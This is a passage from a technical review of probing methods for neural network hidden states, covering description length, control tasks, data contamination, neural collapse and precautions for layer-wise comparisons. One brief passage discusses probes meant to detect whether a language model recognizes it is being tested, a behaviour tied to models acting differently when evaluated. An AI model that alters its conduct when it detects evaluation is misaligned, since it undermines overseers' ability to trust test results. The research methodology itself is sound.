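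Less training data should therefore lower scores most at the layers where the probe depends on memorizing words, but it also makes every score noisier. Even 1% of Hewitt and Liang's data is about 400 sentences, more than some recent studies have in total.

### Description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) made the amount of data a probe needs part of its score. Suppose two people both have the hidden states, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message, because a label it gives probability $p$ takes only $-\log_2 p$ bits. But the receiver doesn't have the trained probe, so the message must also include the bits needed to learn it.

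Their online code does this without sending any weights. The sender divides the examples into blocks and sends the labels of the first block with no probe at all, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ classes. Both people then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the second. They retrain on both blocks before encoding the third, and so on. The total length is

$$L = n_1\log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{block } i+1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_j\mid h_j)$$

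where $n_1$ is the size of the first block, $S$ is the number of blocks, and $\theta_i$ are the probe's parameters after training on the first $i$ blocks.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples with two classes, split into blocks of 100, 400 and 500. The labels in the first block take 100 bits to encode at any layer. At layer X, the probe has learned the task after 100 examples, and each remaining label takes 0.2 bits, for a total of 280. At layer Y, the labels in the second block take 0.8 bits each and those in the third take 0.2, for a total of 520. Both probes end up equally good, so an ordinary curve would be level between the two layers, but the description length is much shorter at layer X. On a control task, the description length tends to be long even when the final accuracy is high, because the probe has to learn each word's label separately.

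Description length also puts frozen and re-trained readouts on the same scale. The output head needs no training on the labels, so the length of its message is its total loss. If it averaged 0.25 bits per label at layer X, the message would take 250 bits. The fully trained probe has a lower loss per label, but its message is 30 bits longer because it had to learn the task. With many more examples, the probe's lower loss would outweigh the bits used for learning, and its message would be shorter than the output head's.

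Voita and Titov report that description length was more informative than accuracy and more stable when they changed the probe's settings. Description length still depends on the family of probes, the block sizes and the amount of data. The amount of data can reverse the ranking of models, as it did for Dubois and colleagues' image models between a few labels per class and the full set.

### Conditional probing

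When a researcher already suspects a particular shortcut, it may be simpler to make it available at every layer. This is the idea behind the conditional probing of Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues. Let $b$ be a baseline, such as the word's input embedding. The researcher trains one probe on $b$ alone and another on $b$ and the hidden state together, and measures the improvement:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h_\ell\to Y\mid b) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid b) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid b,h_\ell)$$

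The first term is the same at every layer, so the shape of the curve depends only on the second. The probe already has the word, so a layer's score doesn't rise when the word is easy to identify from that layer or fall when the word's identity has been lost. This is why the decline in RoBERTa's later layers became smaller.

In ELMo, the first layer scores slightly higher than the second under conditional probing, but the second scores much higher under selectivity. Selectivity subtracts everything the probe can memorize about words, whether or not it helps with the real task. Conditional probing subtracts only what the baseline contributes to that task, so it seems the better correction for comparing layers when the researcher knows what the shortcut is. It does not correct for shortcuts that the baseline leaves out, and its second probe has more parameters, which makes overfitting easier.

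### Words the probe has never seen

A control task based on word identity works only if the training words reappear in the test set. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) decided against one for this reason in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*. They asked language models how often a letter occurs in a word, such as "p" in "apple". On a test set balanced between counts of one, two and three, the models did little better than guessing. Linear probes at the word's last token recovered the count with more than 80% accuracy at most layers. Datta and colleagues conclude that the models compute the answer and then suppress it near the output, so it matters whether the probes computed the count themselves.

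No word occurred in both the training and the test data, so a control probe with a random label for each word would score at chance. Selectivity would then give no information beyond the real probe's accuracy. Datta and colleagues are right about this, and it follows from Hewitt and Liang's own upper limit on control accuracy.

Their further claim that new combinations of tokens make memorization "structurally impossible" goes too far. The words were new, but their tokens could have appeared in training words. If the hidden state shows that a word ends in "ness", a probe can learn from other words that this ending adds two to the count of "s". It could then count letters in a new word by adding up memorized counts for its tokens. A control task could test for this by assigning each token a random number and training the probe to predict the sum for each word. Longer words also tend to contain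 more of any given letter, so a probe that read only the word's length would probably beat chance.

Datta and colleagues also probed single tokens in Qwen2.5-3B, with no token shared between the training and test sets, and accuracy exceeded 90% in the early layers. This is good evidence that the model represents the spelling of individual tokens, but the evidence that it adds up the letters across a whole word is weaker.

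Controls can still be useful when the test inputs are new. Nadaf also tested on unseen inputs, so his shuffled copies couldn't benefit from memorizing particular objects, but they still showed that the colour task was easy to guess. Guessing would have helped Datta and colleagues' probes less, because their training data had about equal numbers of words for each count.

Mao and colleagues train the language model itself without labels, using reinforcement learning with random rewards. These rewards carry no information about the correct answers, so the researchers treat any improvement as a sign of ability that the model already had. In one experiment, the score of a version of OLMo-2 on synthetic arithmetic problems rose from 13.5% to as much as 80%. But the average gain over the 16 runs was only 4.5 points, and choosing the best run requires the correct answers. The method also scores the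 model as a whole, so it doesn't show how results vary across layers.

### Position, prompt and wording

Word identity is the natural shortcut for a probe that predicts parts of speech, but probes for other tasks can use different shortcuts. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, adapted control tasks to positions in a chain of written reasoning. They copied hidden states from the chain, one at a time, into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled each state by whether copying it produced the correct answer, then trained linear probes to predict the label.

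Across 25 tasks, the probes had a mean AUC of 0.84 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The Llama data contained 1.77 million hidden states from only 9,120 questions. States from the same chain are strongly correlated, so Mehrafarin and Konstas kept all of a question's states in the same split. Otherwise, a probe could have been trained on near copies of its test examples.

Earlier positions in the chain produced the correct answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore do well just by estimating the position, and two controls were used to check for this. The first gives each position a random label, the same for every question, and measures how well the probe can read position. The second shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. This keeps each position's success rate but removes any link to the particular question, so it measures how well the probe would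 do using those rates alone. The table gives the AUC in Llama.

| Layer | Real labels | Random label for each position | Real labels shuffled within positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.819 | 0.625 | 0.551 |
| 29 | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| 31 | 0.838 | 0.620 | 0.552 |

The shuffled control hardly changes, so position can't explain the rise from layer 27 to 29. But these are averages, and the results differ greatly between tasks. On multi-step arithmetic, the shuffled control reached about 0.70, compared with 0.88 for the real probe. Mehrafarin and Konstas report positive selectivity against this control for all 50 combinations of task and model, but one of those probes had an AUC of only 0.524. Its selectivity was positive because the control happened to score 0.482, slightly worse than guessing.

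Jalal-Kamali had to separate what a model was about to do from what the prompt said. The prompts were mildly objectionable requests, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. Llama-3.3-70B asked for clarification in 42 of 100 cases and gave a substantive answer in the rest. Probes on the hidden state just before the response predicted which it would do, with a balanced accuracy of 0.63 at layer 0, 0.74 at layer 20, and between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 onward.

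Jalal-Kamali shuffled the labels and repeated the fitting procedure 200 times per layer. From layer 16 onward, the real score beat all 200 shuffled runs (p = 1/201, or about 0.005). Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a probe that reads only the prompt would pass the same test. As a second baseline, Jalal-Kamali fitted probes to Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model that had not written any of the responses. These probes scored 0.72, probably because ambiguous prompts invite requests for clarification and the small model also represents that ambiguity.

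On a plot of accuracy by layer, this baseline is a horizontal line at 0.72. The large model's curve is barely above it by layer 20, so the early part of the curve is not evidence that the model is preparing its own response. The later layers are about 14 points above the line. Some of that margin could come from the larger model representing the prompt in more detail, as Jalal-Kamali concedes. Another large model would have been a stricter baseline. The differences among the late layers mean little, because with 100 prompts the standard error of an accuracy near 0.87 is about 3 points.

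Jalal-Kamali got stronger evidence from an intervention that added the difference between the two groups' average hidden states at layer 40 during generation. This raised the rate of clarification requests on test prompts from 40% to 86%, and subtracting the difference lowered it to zero.

A baseline can also work without neural networks. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) probed five language models for facts about people in short stories, such as whether someone acted intentionally or had a duty to prevent harm. When they used stories written from templates, they always tested the probes on a type of scenario missing from the training data. Intention and obligation were the easiest to read, with balanced accuracy approaching 90% in the three larger models.

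Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near chance. A classifier that used only the stories' word frequencies was a harder baseline, and the probes beat it at most layers of the three larger models. Yu and colleagues don't report the same for the two smaller ones. At layers where the probes score below this classifier, their accuracy gives no reason to think that the network has added information beyond the stories' wording.

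The comparison may still favour the probes, because the models reasoned in writing before giving a judgment and the probes read the hidden state at the point of judgment. If a model had just written that someone acted on purpose, a probe could detect this, but the text classifier received only the story. The comparison would be fairer if the classifier also received the written reasoning.

### New corpora

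All of these controls use data like the probe's training data. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, tested probes on data from a different source. The probes predicted language learners' proficiency from their essays, on the standard European scale from A1 to C2. The study used five types of probe, seven embedding models, and 6,049 essays from nine corpora in seven languages.

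When the training and test data both include essays from every corpus, a probe can estimate an essay's level by identifying which corpus it came from. Of the 806 Italian essays, 96% were at level A2 or B1, while in one English corpus, 76% were at B2 or above. To remove this advantage, the researchers also held out one corpus at a time.

The table gives agreement with human ratings, averaged over layers and probe types, on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance and larger errors count for more. The last row is for a classifier that used only essay length, average sentence length and average word length.

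| Model | Familiar corpora | Held-out corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 0.661 | 0.372 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.643 | 0.352 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.626 | 0.384 |
| E5-Large, 0.6 billion | 0.601 | 0.420 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.572 | 0.360 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.533 | 0.317 |
| Gemma, 0.3 billion | 0.475 | 0.311 |
| Surface features | 0.446 | 0.336 |

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan report an overall fall from 0.587 to 0.379, although the averages in the table imply about 0.36 for held-out corpora. E5-Large rose from fourth place to first in the ranking, and two models fell below the three surface features. The middle layers did best on familiar corpora, but on held-out corpora the best model and the best type of probe changed irregularly from layer to layer, so the curves did not consistently show where a model represents proficiency.

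Some of the fall may come from the measure. Agreement scores of this kind tend to be lower when the essays cover a narrow range of levels, and a single corpus covers a narrower range than all nine together. The surface features also lost a quarter of their score, but all seven models lost more, so the probes had probably learned more corpus-specific information than the surface features captured.

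A probe's overfitting can also look like a change in the model. In the study's 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, the scores of linear regression probes fell in the later layers, and the paper suggests that proficiency becomes nonlinear from around layer 25. But ordinal regression, which also reads a single direction in the hidden state, held up better. On familiar corpora, linear regression scored 0.624 and ordinal regression 0.629 in the smallest Qwen3, whose hidden states have 1,024 numbers. In the largest, whose hidden states have 4,096, they scored 0.531 and 0.647. The training set had only about 4,800 essays, so a linear regression with 4,096 inputs would have fitted a lot of noise unless the researchers strongly regularized it. The decline in the later layers may therefore be due to the regression rather than a change in how the model represents proficiency.

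## Probes trained on data the model has already seen

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan held out a whole corpus of essays from the probe's training data. The embedding models' training data may still include some of those essays, because developers train these models on large amounts of public text. If a model's hidden states are different for examples in its own training data, a probe trained on those examples may learn a rule that fails on new ones.

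### Inputs, labels and test items

The possible problems depend on whether the model saw only the texts or also their labels. A language model may have read a text in pre-training without seeing the researcher's labels for it. Its hidden states for that text may be more detailed or better organized than those for a new text, but they can't contain the labels unless the labels can be inferred from the text or appeared next to it in the training data.

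A supervised image classifier is trained on labelled images. Training pushes the hidden states of every training image towards the correct class, including images that the classifier would get wrong if they were new. A probe fitted to the same images therefore uses features that already partly encode the labels.

The probe's test items may also have been in the model's training data. The probe's score then measures performance only on examples the model has seen, even if the researcher kept the test items out of the probe's own training set. When the items come from a benchmark, researchers call this contamination. Benchmark questions often circulate online with their answers, so the model may have seen the labels too.

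### An entry that works only on seen examples

Suppose a hidden state has two entries, each +1 or −1, and the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The "reliable" entry agrees with the label 80% of the time on all data. The "memory" entry equals the label on every example the model has seen and is random on new ones.

A linear probe fitted to seen examples gives the memory entry the larger weight, because that entry is always correct on those examples. The two entries have the same size, so the larger weight decides every prediction. A probe fitted to new examples relies on the other entry, because the memory entry is useless on them.

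| Probe fitted to | Accuracy on seen examples | Accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| Seen examples | 100% | 50% |
| New examples | 80% | 80% |

Ordinary held-out testing does not reveal this, because a researcher who fits the probe to half of the seen examples and tests it on the other half will measure 100%.

Mixing in some new examples helps only if there are enough of them. If a share $p$ of the probe's training examples is familiar to the model, the memory entry agrees with the label with probability

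$$p + \frac{1-p}{2} = \frac{1+p}{2}$$

The probe relies on the memory entry when that entry's accuracy on the training set exceeds 0.8, which happens when $p$, the fraction of training examples the model has already seen, is above 0.6. With plenty of data, accuracy on new examples therefore stays at 80% until $p$ reaches 0.6, then drops to 50%. A real hidden state has thousands of entries, so the change would be more gradual.

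The error can also distort a curve of probe accuracy over depth. Suppose the memory entry exists only in the last few layers. Probes fitted and tested on seen examples would rise in accuracy from 80% to 100% there, and the researcher might conclude that those layers compute the label. On new examples, the accuracy of the same probes would fall from 80% to 50%. Probes fitted to new examples would stay at 80% throughout, which correctly describes what the network can do with unfamiliar input.

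Statisticians know this problem from stacking, in which a second-stage model combines the predictions of several first-stage models. Suppose one first-stage model copies the label of the most similar training example. On its own training data it is always right, because the most similar example is the example itself, so a second-stage model fitted to those predictions would rely on it entirely. The standard solution is to divide the data into parts and predict each part with first-stage models fitted to the others. A probe is a second-stage model that takes hidden states instead of predictions. Few researchers can afford to pre-train a language model several times with different parts of the data left out, so they usually need to train the probe on data that was not used to train the language model.

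### Networks that saw the labels

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko et al., 2022) compares probes fitted to data the network has already seen with probes fitted to data it has not. The researchers trained a network on a labelled data set, discarded its last layer and fitted a new linear layer to the hidden states below it. Their data sets contain misleading associations. In Waterbirds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from land birds, 95% of the training images show the bird against the matching background. The researchers therefore fitted the new layer to equal numbers of examples from each combination of class and misleading feature, and reported accuracy on the combination where the classifier did worst.

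| Last layer fitted to | Waterbirds | CelebA (hair colour) | MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | CivilComments (toxic comments) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training, no refitting | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Balanced training data | 90.2% | 80.7% | 71.5% | 58.0% |
| Balanced held-out data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Balanced training data, rare groups new to the network | 89.9% | 89.0% | 73.0% | 66.5% |

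On all four data sets, a last layer fitted to held-out data did better than one fitted to the model's training data. The amount of data can't explain the difference on MultiNLI, where the smallest group has 613 held-out examples and 1,521 training examples.

Kirichenko and colleagues think the difference arose because the network had adjusted its weights to the rare training examples, so their hidden states no longer resembled those of rare test examples. To check this, they trained the network without the rare groups, then used those groups to fit the last layer. On CelebA, accuracy rose from 80.7% to 89.0%, even though the network had trained on less data.

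The results on Waterbirds fit this explanation less well. The researchers plotted the hidden states and found a clear shift, but removing the rare groups from the network's training didn't improve the score. The network may have learned worse features without them, which would offset the benefit. Without refitting, the network's accuracy on the worst group fell from 74.9% to 31.9%.

Ordinary probe overfitting lowered accuracy by similar amounts. When the researchers fitted the last layer to held-out data without their usual penalty on large weights, accuracy fell by about 5 points on Waterbirds and 2 on CelebA. Using data the model had already seen lowered it by about 3 and 8 points, respectively. Regularizing the probe addresses only overfitting, since the memory entry in the example above would remain under any reasonable penalty.

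### Class clusters on training and test data

A phenomenon called neural collapse shows how seen and new examples can come to differ. If a classifier keeps training after it has fitted all its training examples, the last hidden states of each class tend to converge on a single point. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured this with the ratio

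$$\frac{\text{average squared distance of examples from their class mean}}{\text{average squared distance of class means from the overall mean}}$$

which is zero when every example sits exactly on its class mean. They trained three types of network on five sets of small images. The ratio usually fell close to zero on the training images, but it stayed well above zero on the test images in every case. With more training images, the test clusters became tighter and the training clusters looser, so the two moved towards each other.

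Once the clusters have collapsed, nearly any direction that separates the class means classifies the training images perfectly. New images still vary around the means, and some directions classify them much more accurately than others, but a probe can no longer learn which ones from the training images.

*Neural Collapse* (2022), a review of the field, objects that a small network's test clusters on one data set were about as tight as a much larger network's training clusters on ImageNet. Whether test data "collapses" therefore depends on the data and the threshold for collapse. This is a fair criticism of the absolute claim, but a probe is affected by the difference between seen and new examples in the same network, and the review also notes that the small network's test clusters were looser than its training clusters.

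Collapse can also lower a probe's score. Hui and colleagues consider a network trained to sort ten kinds of image into two groups of five, such as animals and objects. If the images in each group collapse to one point, no probe can tell the five kinds apart, so accuracy on the ten-way task can't exceed 20%. A probe for distinctions finer than the network's training labels might therefore recover less information from training images than from new ones.

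Hui and colleagues measured how collapse depends on depth in a network with three hidden layers, trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. The last hidden layer collapsed soonest and most, and the first hidden layer collapsed least. This suggests that probes near the output are most at risk when a researcher reuses the training data. The evidence is weak because it comes from one small network and the layer-by-layer measurement covered only training images. A direct test would compare the clusters of seen and new images at every layer.

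### Networks that saw only the inputs

Many image networks learn from unlabelled images, for example by matching altered copies of the same picture. Researchers then often fit a linear classifier to the network's representations of the same images, this time with labels. *For self-supervised learning, Rationality implies generalization, provably* (Bansal, Kaplun and Barak, 2020) studies how much worse such a classifier does on new images than on those images.

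They repeat the fit after replacing a small share $\eta$ of the labels, usually 5%, with random ones, while still scoring predictions against the true labels. Let Train and Test be the accuracies of the original classifier, $\text{Train}_\eta$ the accuracy of the refitted classifier on all its training images, and $\text{Wrong}_\eta$ its accuracy on just the images with a wrong label. The difference between training and test accuracy then splits into three parts:

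$$\text{Train} - \text{Test} = \underbrace{(\text{Train} - \text{Train}_\eta)}_{\text{robustness}} + \underbrace{(\text{Train}_\eta - \text{Wrong}_\eta)}_{\text{memorization}} + \underbrace{(\text{Wrong}_\eta - \text{Test})}_{\text{rationality}}$$

Bansal and colleagues count a negative part as zero, which turns the equation into an upper bound. The robustness gap measures how much the wrong labels harm the classifier overall. The memorization gap is large if the classifier reproduces the wrong labels. The rationality gap compares images that had a wrong label with new images that had no label. A wrong label should be no more helpful than no label, so this gap should be about zero.

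A simple classifier can't memorize much. Bansal and colleagues prove that the memorization gap is at most

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\sqrt{\frac{C}{2n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training images and $C$ measures the complexity of the simple classifier. The complexity of the network below it doesn't matter. The bound holds only if the network learned without labels.

The seen-data problem would appear in the rationality gap. Bansal and colleagues imagine a network that produces good hidden states for its training images and all zeros for any other image. Suppose a linear probe on these states is right on 94% of the training images in a ten-class task. A few wrong labels barely affect the probe, so it is also right on nearly 94% of the mislabelled images. On new images its accuracy falls to chance, 10%. The memorization gap is almost zero because the probe has memorized nothing, but the rationality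 gap is about 84 points, and limiting the probe's complexity would not help.

In practice, the rationality gap was close to zero for most of the self-supervised networks tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A linear classifier on one of them, SimCLR, scored 94% on the training images and 92% on new ones. When Bansal and colleagues randomized all the labels, the linear classifiers could fit only 15% to 25% of them, whereas earlier work had found that a network trained end to end could fit 100%.

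This result is fairly reassuring for probes on inputs that a network has seen without labels. It covers only the hidden states that the methods normally use for classification, so other layers could behave differently. Bansal and colleagues also know of no proof that the rationality gap must be small. The gap grew when they added altered copies of the training images, which made the training data less like the test data.

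### Seen text in language models

Language models usually read most of their pre-training text only a few times, so any traces it leaves may be faint. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) uses two families of open models whose developers published all the pre-training data, so it can count how often each sentence occurred. It tests whether the family that saw a sentence more often predicts it with a lower loss. The difference was within the noise for sentences with 1 to 1,000 copies and became visible only above that. However, loss summarizes the model's output, and hidden states could carry a trace that the loss doesn't reveal.

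Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, measured both at each layer. They trained a linear probe to predict the next token and compared it with the logit lens. In one experiment they fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on 64 mathematics problems with written solutions and kept 64 similar problems unseen. Fine-tuning can improve predictions on both sets, so for each readout they calculated

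$$(\text{change on seen problems}) - (\text{change on unseen problems})$$

In the deep layers, both readouts improved more on seen problems than on unseen ones. The difference was 0.042 nats (the natural-log unit of cross-entropy loss) per token for the trained probe and 0.182 for the output head, so the readout gap shrank by 0.140 nats more on seen problems. A researcher who measured the gap only on seen text would overestimate how much of the information is already in the output's format for new text.

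The hidden states may have changed more than the probe's smaller advantage suggests. The researchers had to limit the probe's capacity and fit it to few problems, so it may have missed information that the output head could use. They therefore treat its score as a lower bound.

Dai and colleagues also studied depth using a different kind of training. Some methods test whether a model has seen a text by training it further with rewards for reconstructing that text. In Tulu2-7B, this training made the output head's predictions worse on all the problems, but less so on those the model had seen before. To locate the effect, they swapped hidden states between the original model and the further-trained one. They found that it arose between layers 8 and 20 for one set of olympiad problems, but could determine only that it arose after layer 8 for a second set.

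Training on a problem doesn't always leave such a trace. In another experiment, Qwen2-7B was trained on 64 problems, among many others, using rewards for correct final answers rather than the written solutions. Its accuracy on those problems rose from 14.1% to 17.0%, while its accuracy on 64 unseen problems fell from 13.2% to 8.8%. Its loss on the written solutions still couldn't distinguish the two sets (AUC 0.494). The accuracy gap is uncertain because there were so few problems, but it suggests that a loss-based check can miss contamination that affects answers.

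### Why the output head is not immune

Freezing an output head stops it from overfitting to the researcher's data, but preserves whatever it learned from the model's training data. The developers trained the head on that data together with the layers below it. In the two-entry example, an output head trained on the seen examples would rely on the memory entry, as the probe did, and would score 100% on seen examples and 50% on new ones.

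Ordinary training also adjusts the hidden states to suit the head. In a language model, lowering the loss on a text moves the last hidden states towards the output-matrix rows of the correct next tokens. This may be why Dai and colleagues found a larger advantage for the output head than for a new probe.

An experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues shows how badly a network's own last layer can fail on data that differs from its training data. They coloured handwritten digits so that the colour matched the class in every training image, and used random colours in the held-out and test images. The colour corresponds to the memory entry, although it was visible in the image and not a trace of memorization. With its original last layer, the network got 0% right on its worst combination of class and colour. A new last layer fitted to held-out images reached 77.3%, compared with 94.5% for a network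 trained on randomly coloured digits from the start. In this case, a frozen readout would have missed information that a probe fitted to new data could find.

### Using probes to detect contamination

If seen examples leave a trace in a model's hidden states, a probe trained to tell items the model may have seen from items it has not could detect it. Dai and colleagues trained such probes on every layer of two models. In Qwen2-7B, the probes separated older Wikipedia passages from ones written after the model's training data ended, with an AUC that peaked at 0.78 around layer 20. In Tulu 3, the probes were trained to separate texts in the model's post-training data from texts left out of it. They reached AUCs of only 0.553 and 0.605 on the two data sets tested, both at the second-to-last layer.

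The higher score is harder to interpret because old and new passages differ in topic and wording, so a probe can separate them without detecting whether the model remembers them. Dai and colleagues compared their probes with a classifier that used only the text, and the Wikipedia probe did much better. But a language model represents topics and dates in more detail than word statistics do, so some of the probe's advantage could come from the subject matter.

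Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, designed a stricter test with a control for each of several ways in which a contamination probe can mislead.

| Control | Error it guards against |
|---|---|
| Choose reference items that nobody could tell from the suspect items by their text | The probe detects differences in topic, style or date |
| Train a classifier that has no access to the model | The two sets differ in ways the researcher overlooked |
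| Read the hidden state before the answer appears | The probe detects whether the model can solve the item |
| Repeat the analysis with random labels | Information leaks from the training folds into the test folds |
| Shuffle the labels many times and refit the probe each time | The significance test ignores noise from fitting the probe |

The text-only classifier separated the two halves of WikiMIA, a widely used Wikipedia data set split by date, with a balanced accuracy of about 86%, so no probe result on that split is evidence of memory. On texts from the training and validation parts of the Pile, a large public corpus, the same kind of classifier scored between 49% and 52%, so these sets were well matched.

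Braun originally planned to subtract the text-only classifier's accuracy from the probe's. In simulations without any contamination, this produced false alarms between 3% and 99% of the time, depending on how many features the text-only classifier had. The final test instead looks at how the probe's accuracy changes with depth:

$$T = \sum_\ell w_\ell\,(a_\ell - b_\ell), \qquad \sum_\ell w_\ell = 0$$

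Here $a_\ell$ is the probe's accuracy at layer $\ell$, and $b_\ell$ is the accuracy of a comparison probe that separates two halves of the reference set, which the model has presumably never seen. The weights $w_\ell$ sum to zero, so any advantage that is the same at every layer cancels.

The comparison probe is necessary because surface differences are easier to read at some layers than at others. On WikiMIA, its accuracy varied by 13 to 29 percentage points across the layers of two Pythia models, usually peaking in the middle. A researcher who assumed it was the same at every layer could mistake that peak for evidence of memory. On the Pile texts, it varied by only 3 to 4 points.

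The test found no contamination in any comparison where its conditions were met. All four comparisons on the Pile were negative. The most informative case was a 1.4-billion-parameter model whose developers had inserted a random half of a benchmark's test questions into its training data. The result was not significant for questions inserted 50 times. For questions inserted 7 times, one of two versions of the test gave $p = 0.0075$, but this rose to 0.0745 when Braun accounted for noise in the comparison probe. It would also be odd for 7 copies to be easier to detect than 50.

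In simulations, the test usually detected a rise of one to two accuracy points between the embedding and the best layer, so it could have missed a smaller one. It would also miss a trace that is equally strong at all depths.

Even a perfect test of this kind wouldn't show that a task probe is safe. In the two-entry example, the memory entry and the reliable entry are each +1 half the time and −1 half the time, on both seen and new examples. Because the averages don't differ, a linear regression trained to tell seen from new examples would score 50%. Yet a task probe fitted to seen examples fails completely on new ones. A contamination probe detects a general sign of familiarity, but it can miss the problem that misleads a task probe, which is that familiarity makes the label easier to read. Comparing task probes fitted to seen data with those fitted to new data tests for this directly.

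### Data that the model cannot have seen

To avoid this problem, Belrose and colleagues fitted the tuned lens to validation text instead of the language model's training text. This is easy when a corpus has a random validation set, though near copies of validation texts may still occur in the training set. Dai and colleagues decided against using the tuned lens in their study, partly because its trained parameters could themselves introduce differences between seen and unseen text.

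Balef and colleagues could generate as much new data as they needed for their per-layer decoders, because transformers for tables are typically trained on synthetic tables. Their logistic regression probes posed a further problem, since the hidden states of a table's labelled rows contain the labels from the start, much like the memory entry. They therefore withheld the labels of half of each table's labelled rows, passed those rows through the model, and fitted the probes to their hidden states. This left the model fewer labelled rows to learn from, but it received the probe's training rows without labels, just as it received the test rows.

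For real text, the best way to ensure that the model hasn't seen the data is to use material that has never been public. The student chat messages in Laubrock's study had never been public, and the newspaper articles had apparently never been available in digital form. Laubrock also kept each human text and all the AI versions made from it in the same part of the data, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognizing a topic from its training data.

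A probe may score lower on new material because the subject or style differs, rather than because the model hasn't seen it before. Only a random split made before the model's training rules this out by design. Braun recommends that benchmark creators set aside a random share of their questions and release it separately, or only to people who agree not to redistribute it. But keeping data private makes results harder to check. Laubrock couldn't share the texts, so the study also used public true and false statements that the models may well have seen.

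## Precautions for comparing layers

A probe's curve over depth can change shape if the model has already seen the data, test information leaks into the training split, settings differ between layers, or one layer scores well by chance. The table lists precautions in the order a researcher needs them, because later steps can't repair badly chosen data.

| Step | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. State the claim: the information is present, linearly available, in the output's format, or used by the model | Evidence for one claim passes for evidence of another |
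| 2. Choose data from outside the model's training set | The probe learns a rule that works only on familiar examples |
| 3. Split by source, entity or template | The test set contains near-copies of training examples |
| 4. Give every layer the same examples, normalization, regularization search and training budget | A difference in settings looks like a difference between layers |
| 5. Run both readouts on the same test items and report the gap | A change of format looks like the arrival of new information |
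| 6. Repeat with weaker and stronger probes, next to control tasks and baselines | The probe's own learning, or its weakness, passes for a property of the layer |
| 7. Choose any "best" layer on validation data | The best layer is only the luckiest |
| 8. Repeat over seeds and splits, with confidence intervals | Noise looks like a trend |
| 9. Change the hidden states and watch the output | A readable property passes for one that the model uses |

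How many of these steps are necessary depends on the claim being made. A researcher who wants to know when the model arrives at its own answer needs both the frozen readout and the interventions, but a developer who only wants the best layer to feed into a classifier can skip them.

### Keeping near-copies together

Many data sets contain several versions of the same item, such as one story with different names. If a random split puts one version in the training set and another in the test set, the probe can answer by recognizing the item.

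Such a leak usually raises the score, but it can lower it. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained probes to detect when a text contradicts the model's stored knowledge. Each example had two versions, one with a conflict and one without. With a random split, held-out accuracy at layer 8 was 24.4%, far below chance, because the training set often contained a near-copy of the test item with the opposite label, and the probe predicted that label. Splitting by example, which keeps both versions on the same side of the split, raised the accuracy to 56%. The same method gave 88% at layer 20, so the leak probably matters most at layers where the probe finds little real signal. If so, it would distort the shape of the accuracy curve across layers as well as its height.

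### The same treatment for every layer

Software can treat one layer differently without the researcher noticing. Yen found that the library used to run Qwen2.5-7B applied the model's final normalization to the last hidden state before returning it. The average length of the vectors fell from 393 at layer 27 to 273 at layer 28, so the last point on the curve was on a different scale. Applying the full output head to this last hidden state would normalize it twice.

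Standardizing each entry to the same mean and spread puts the layers on a common scale, which is good practice for re-trained probes. But if each layer is standardized with its own means and spreads, a frozen readout is no longer frozen, because it effectively gets a different rescaling and offset at each layer. The researcher should use the reference layer's means and spreads for every layer, or report the rescaled version as a separate readout.

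Treating layers equally means running the same search for the regularization penalty at each one, since the best penalty may differ between layers. In their reconstruction experiments, Shen and colleagues chose among nine penalty strengths, from 0.001 to 100,000, and repeated the search for every set of features they compared. A single fixed penalty could favour layers whose hidden states happen to have a scale that suits it.

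Small choices, such as how prompts are worded, can affect a probe's results more than the quantity under study. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined probes meant to show whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers build such a probe from the difference between average hidden states on two kinds of prompt, then report its best score over all layers. Noël wrote 36 pairs of prompt wordings and applied each to four sizes of Qwen2.5. The score rose with model size for 21 pairs and fell for 15, and the correlation between size and score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94.

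Four models are few for a correlation, but each pair's trend largely reproduced on separate halves of the test items. Averaging over more wordings would therefore help, but adding test items wouldn't. Noël also tried 12 implementations that all fitted the published description of the method but differed in details such as which layers the maximum was taken over and whether the average included blank tokens. The choice of implementation accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the score, an order of magnitude more than the choice of model. A curve over layers from one template and one unstated implementation could be just as sensitive to these choices, so a researcher should plot it for several templates and describe the implementation.

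### Measuring the gap and varying the probe

Both readouts should answer the same test items, because their errors overlap and much of the noise then cancels. Let $a$ be the share of items that only the re-trained readout gets right and $b$ the share that only the frozen one gets right. With $n$ independent items, the gap in accuracy is $a-b$, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a+b-(a-b)^2}{n}}$$

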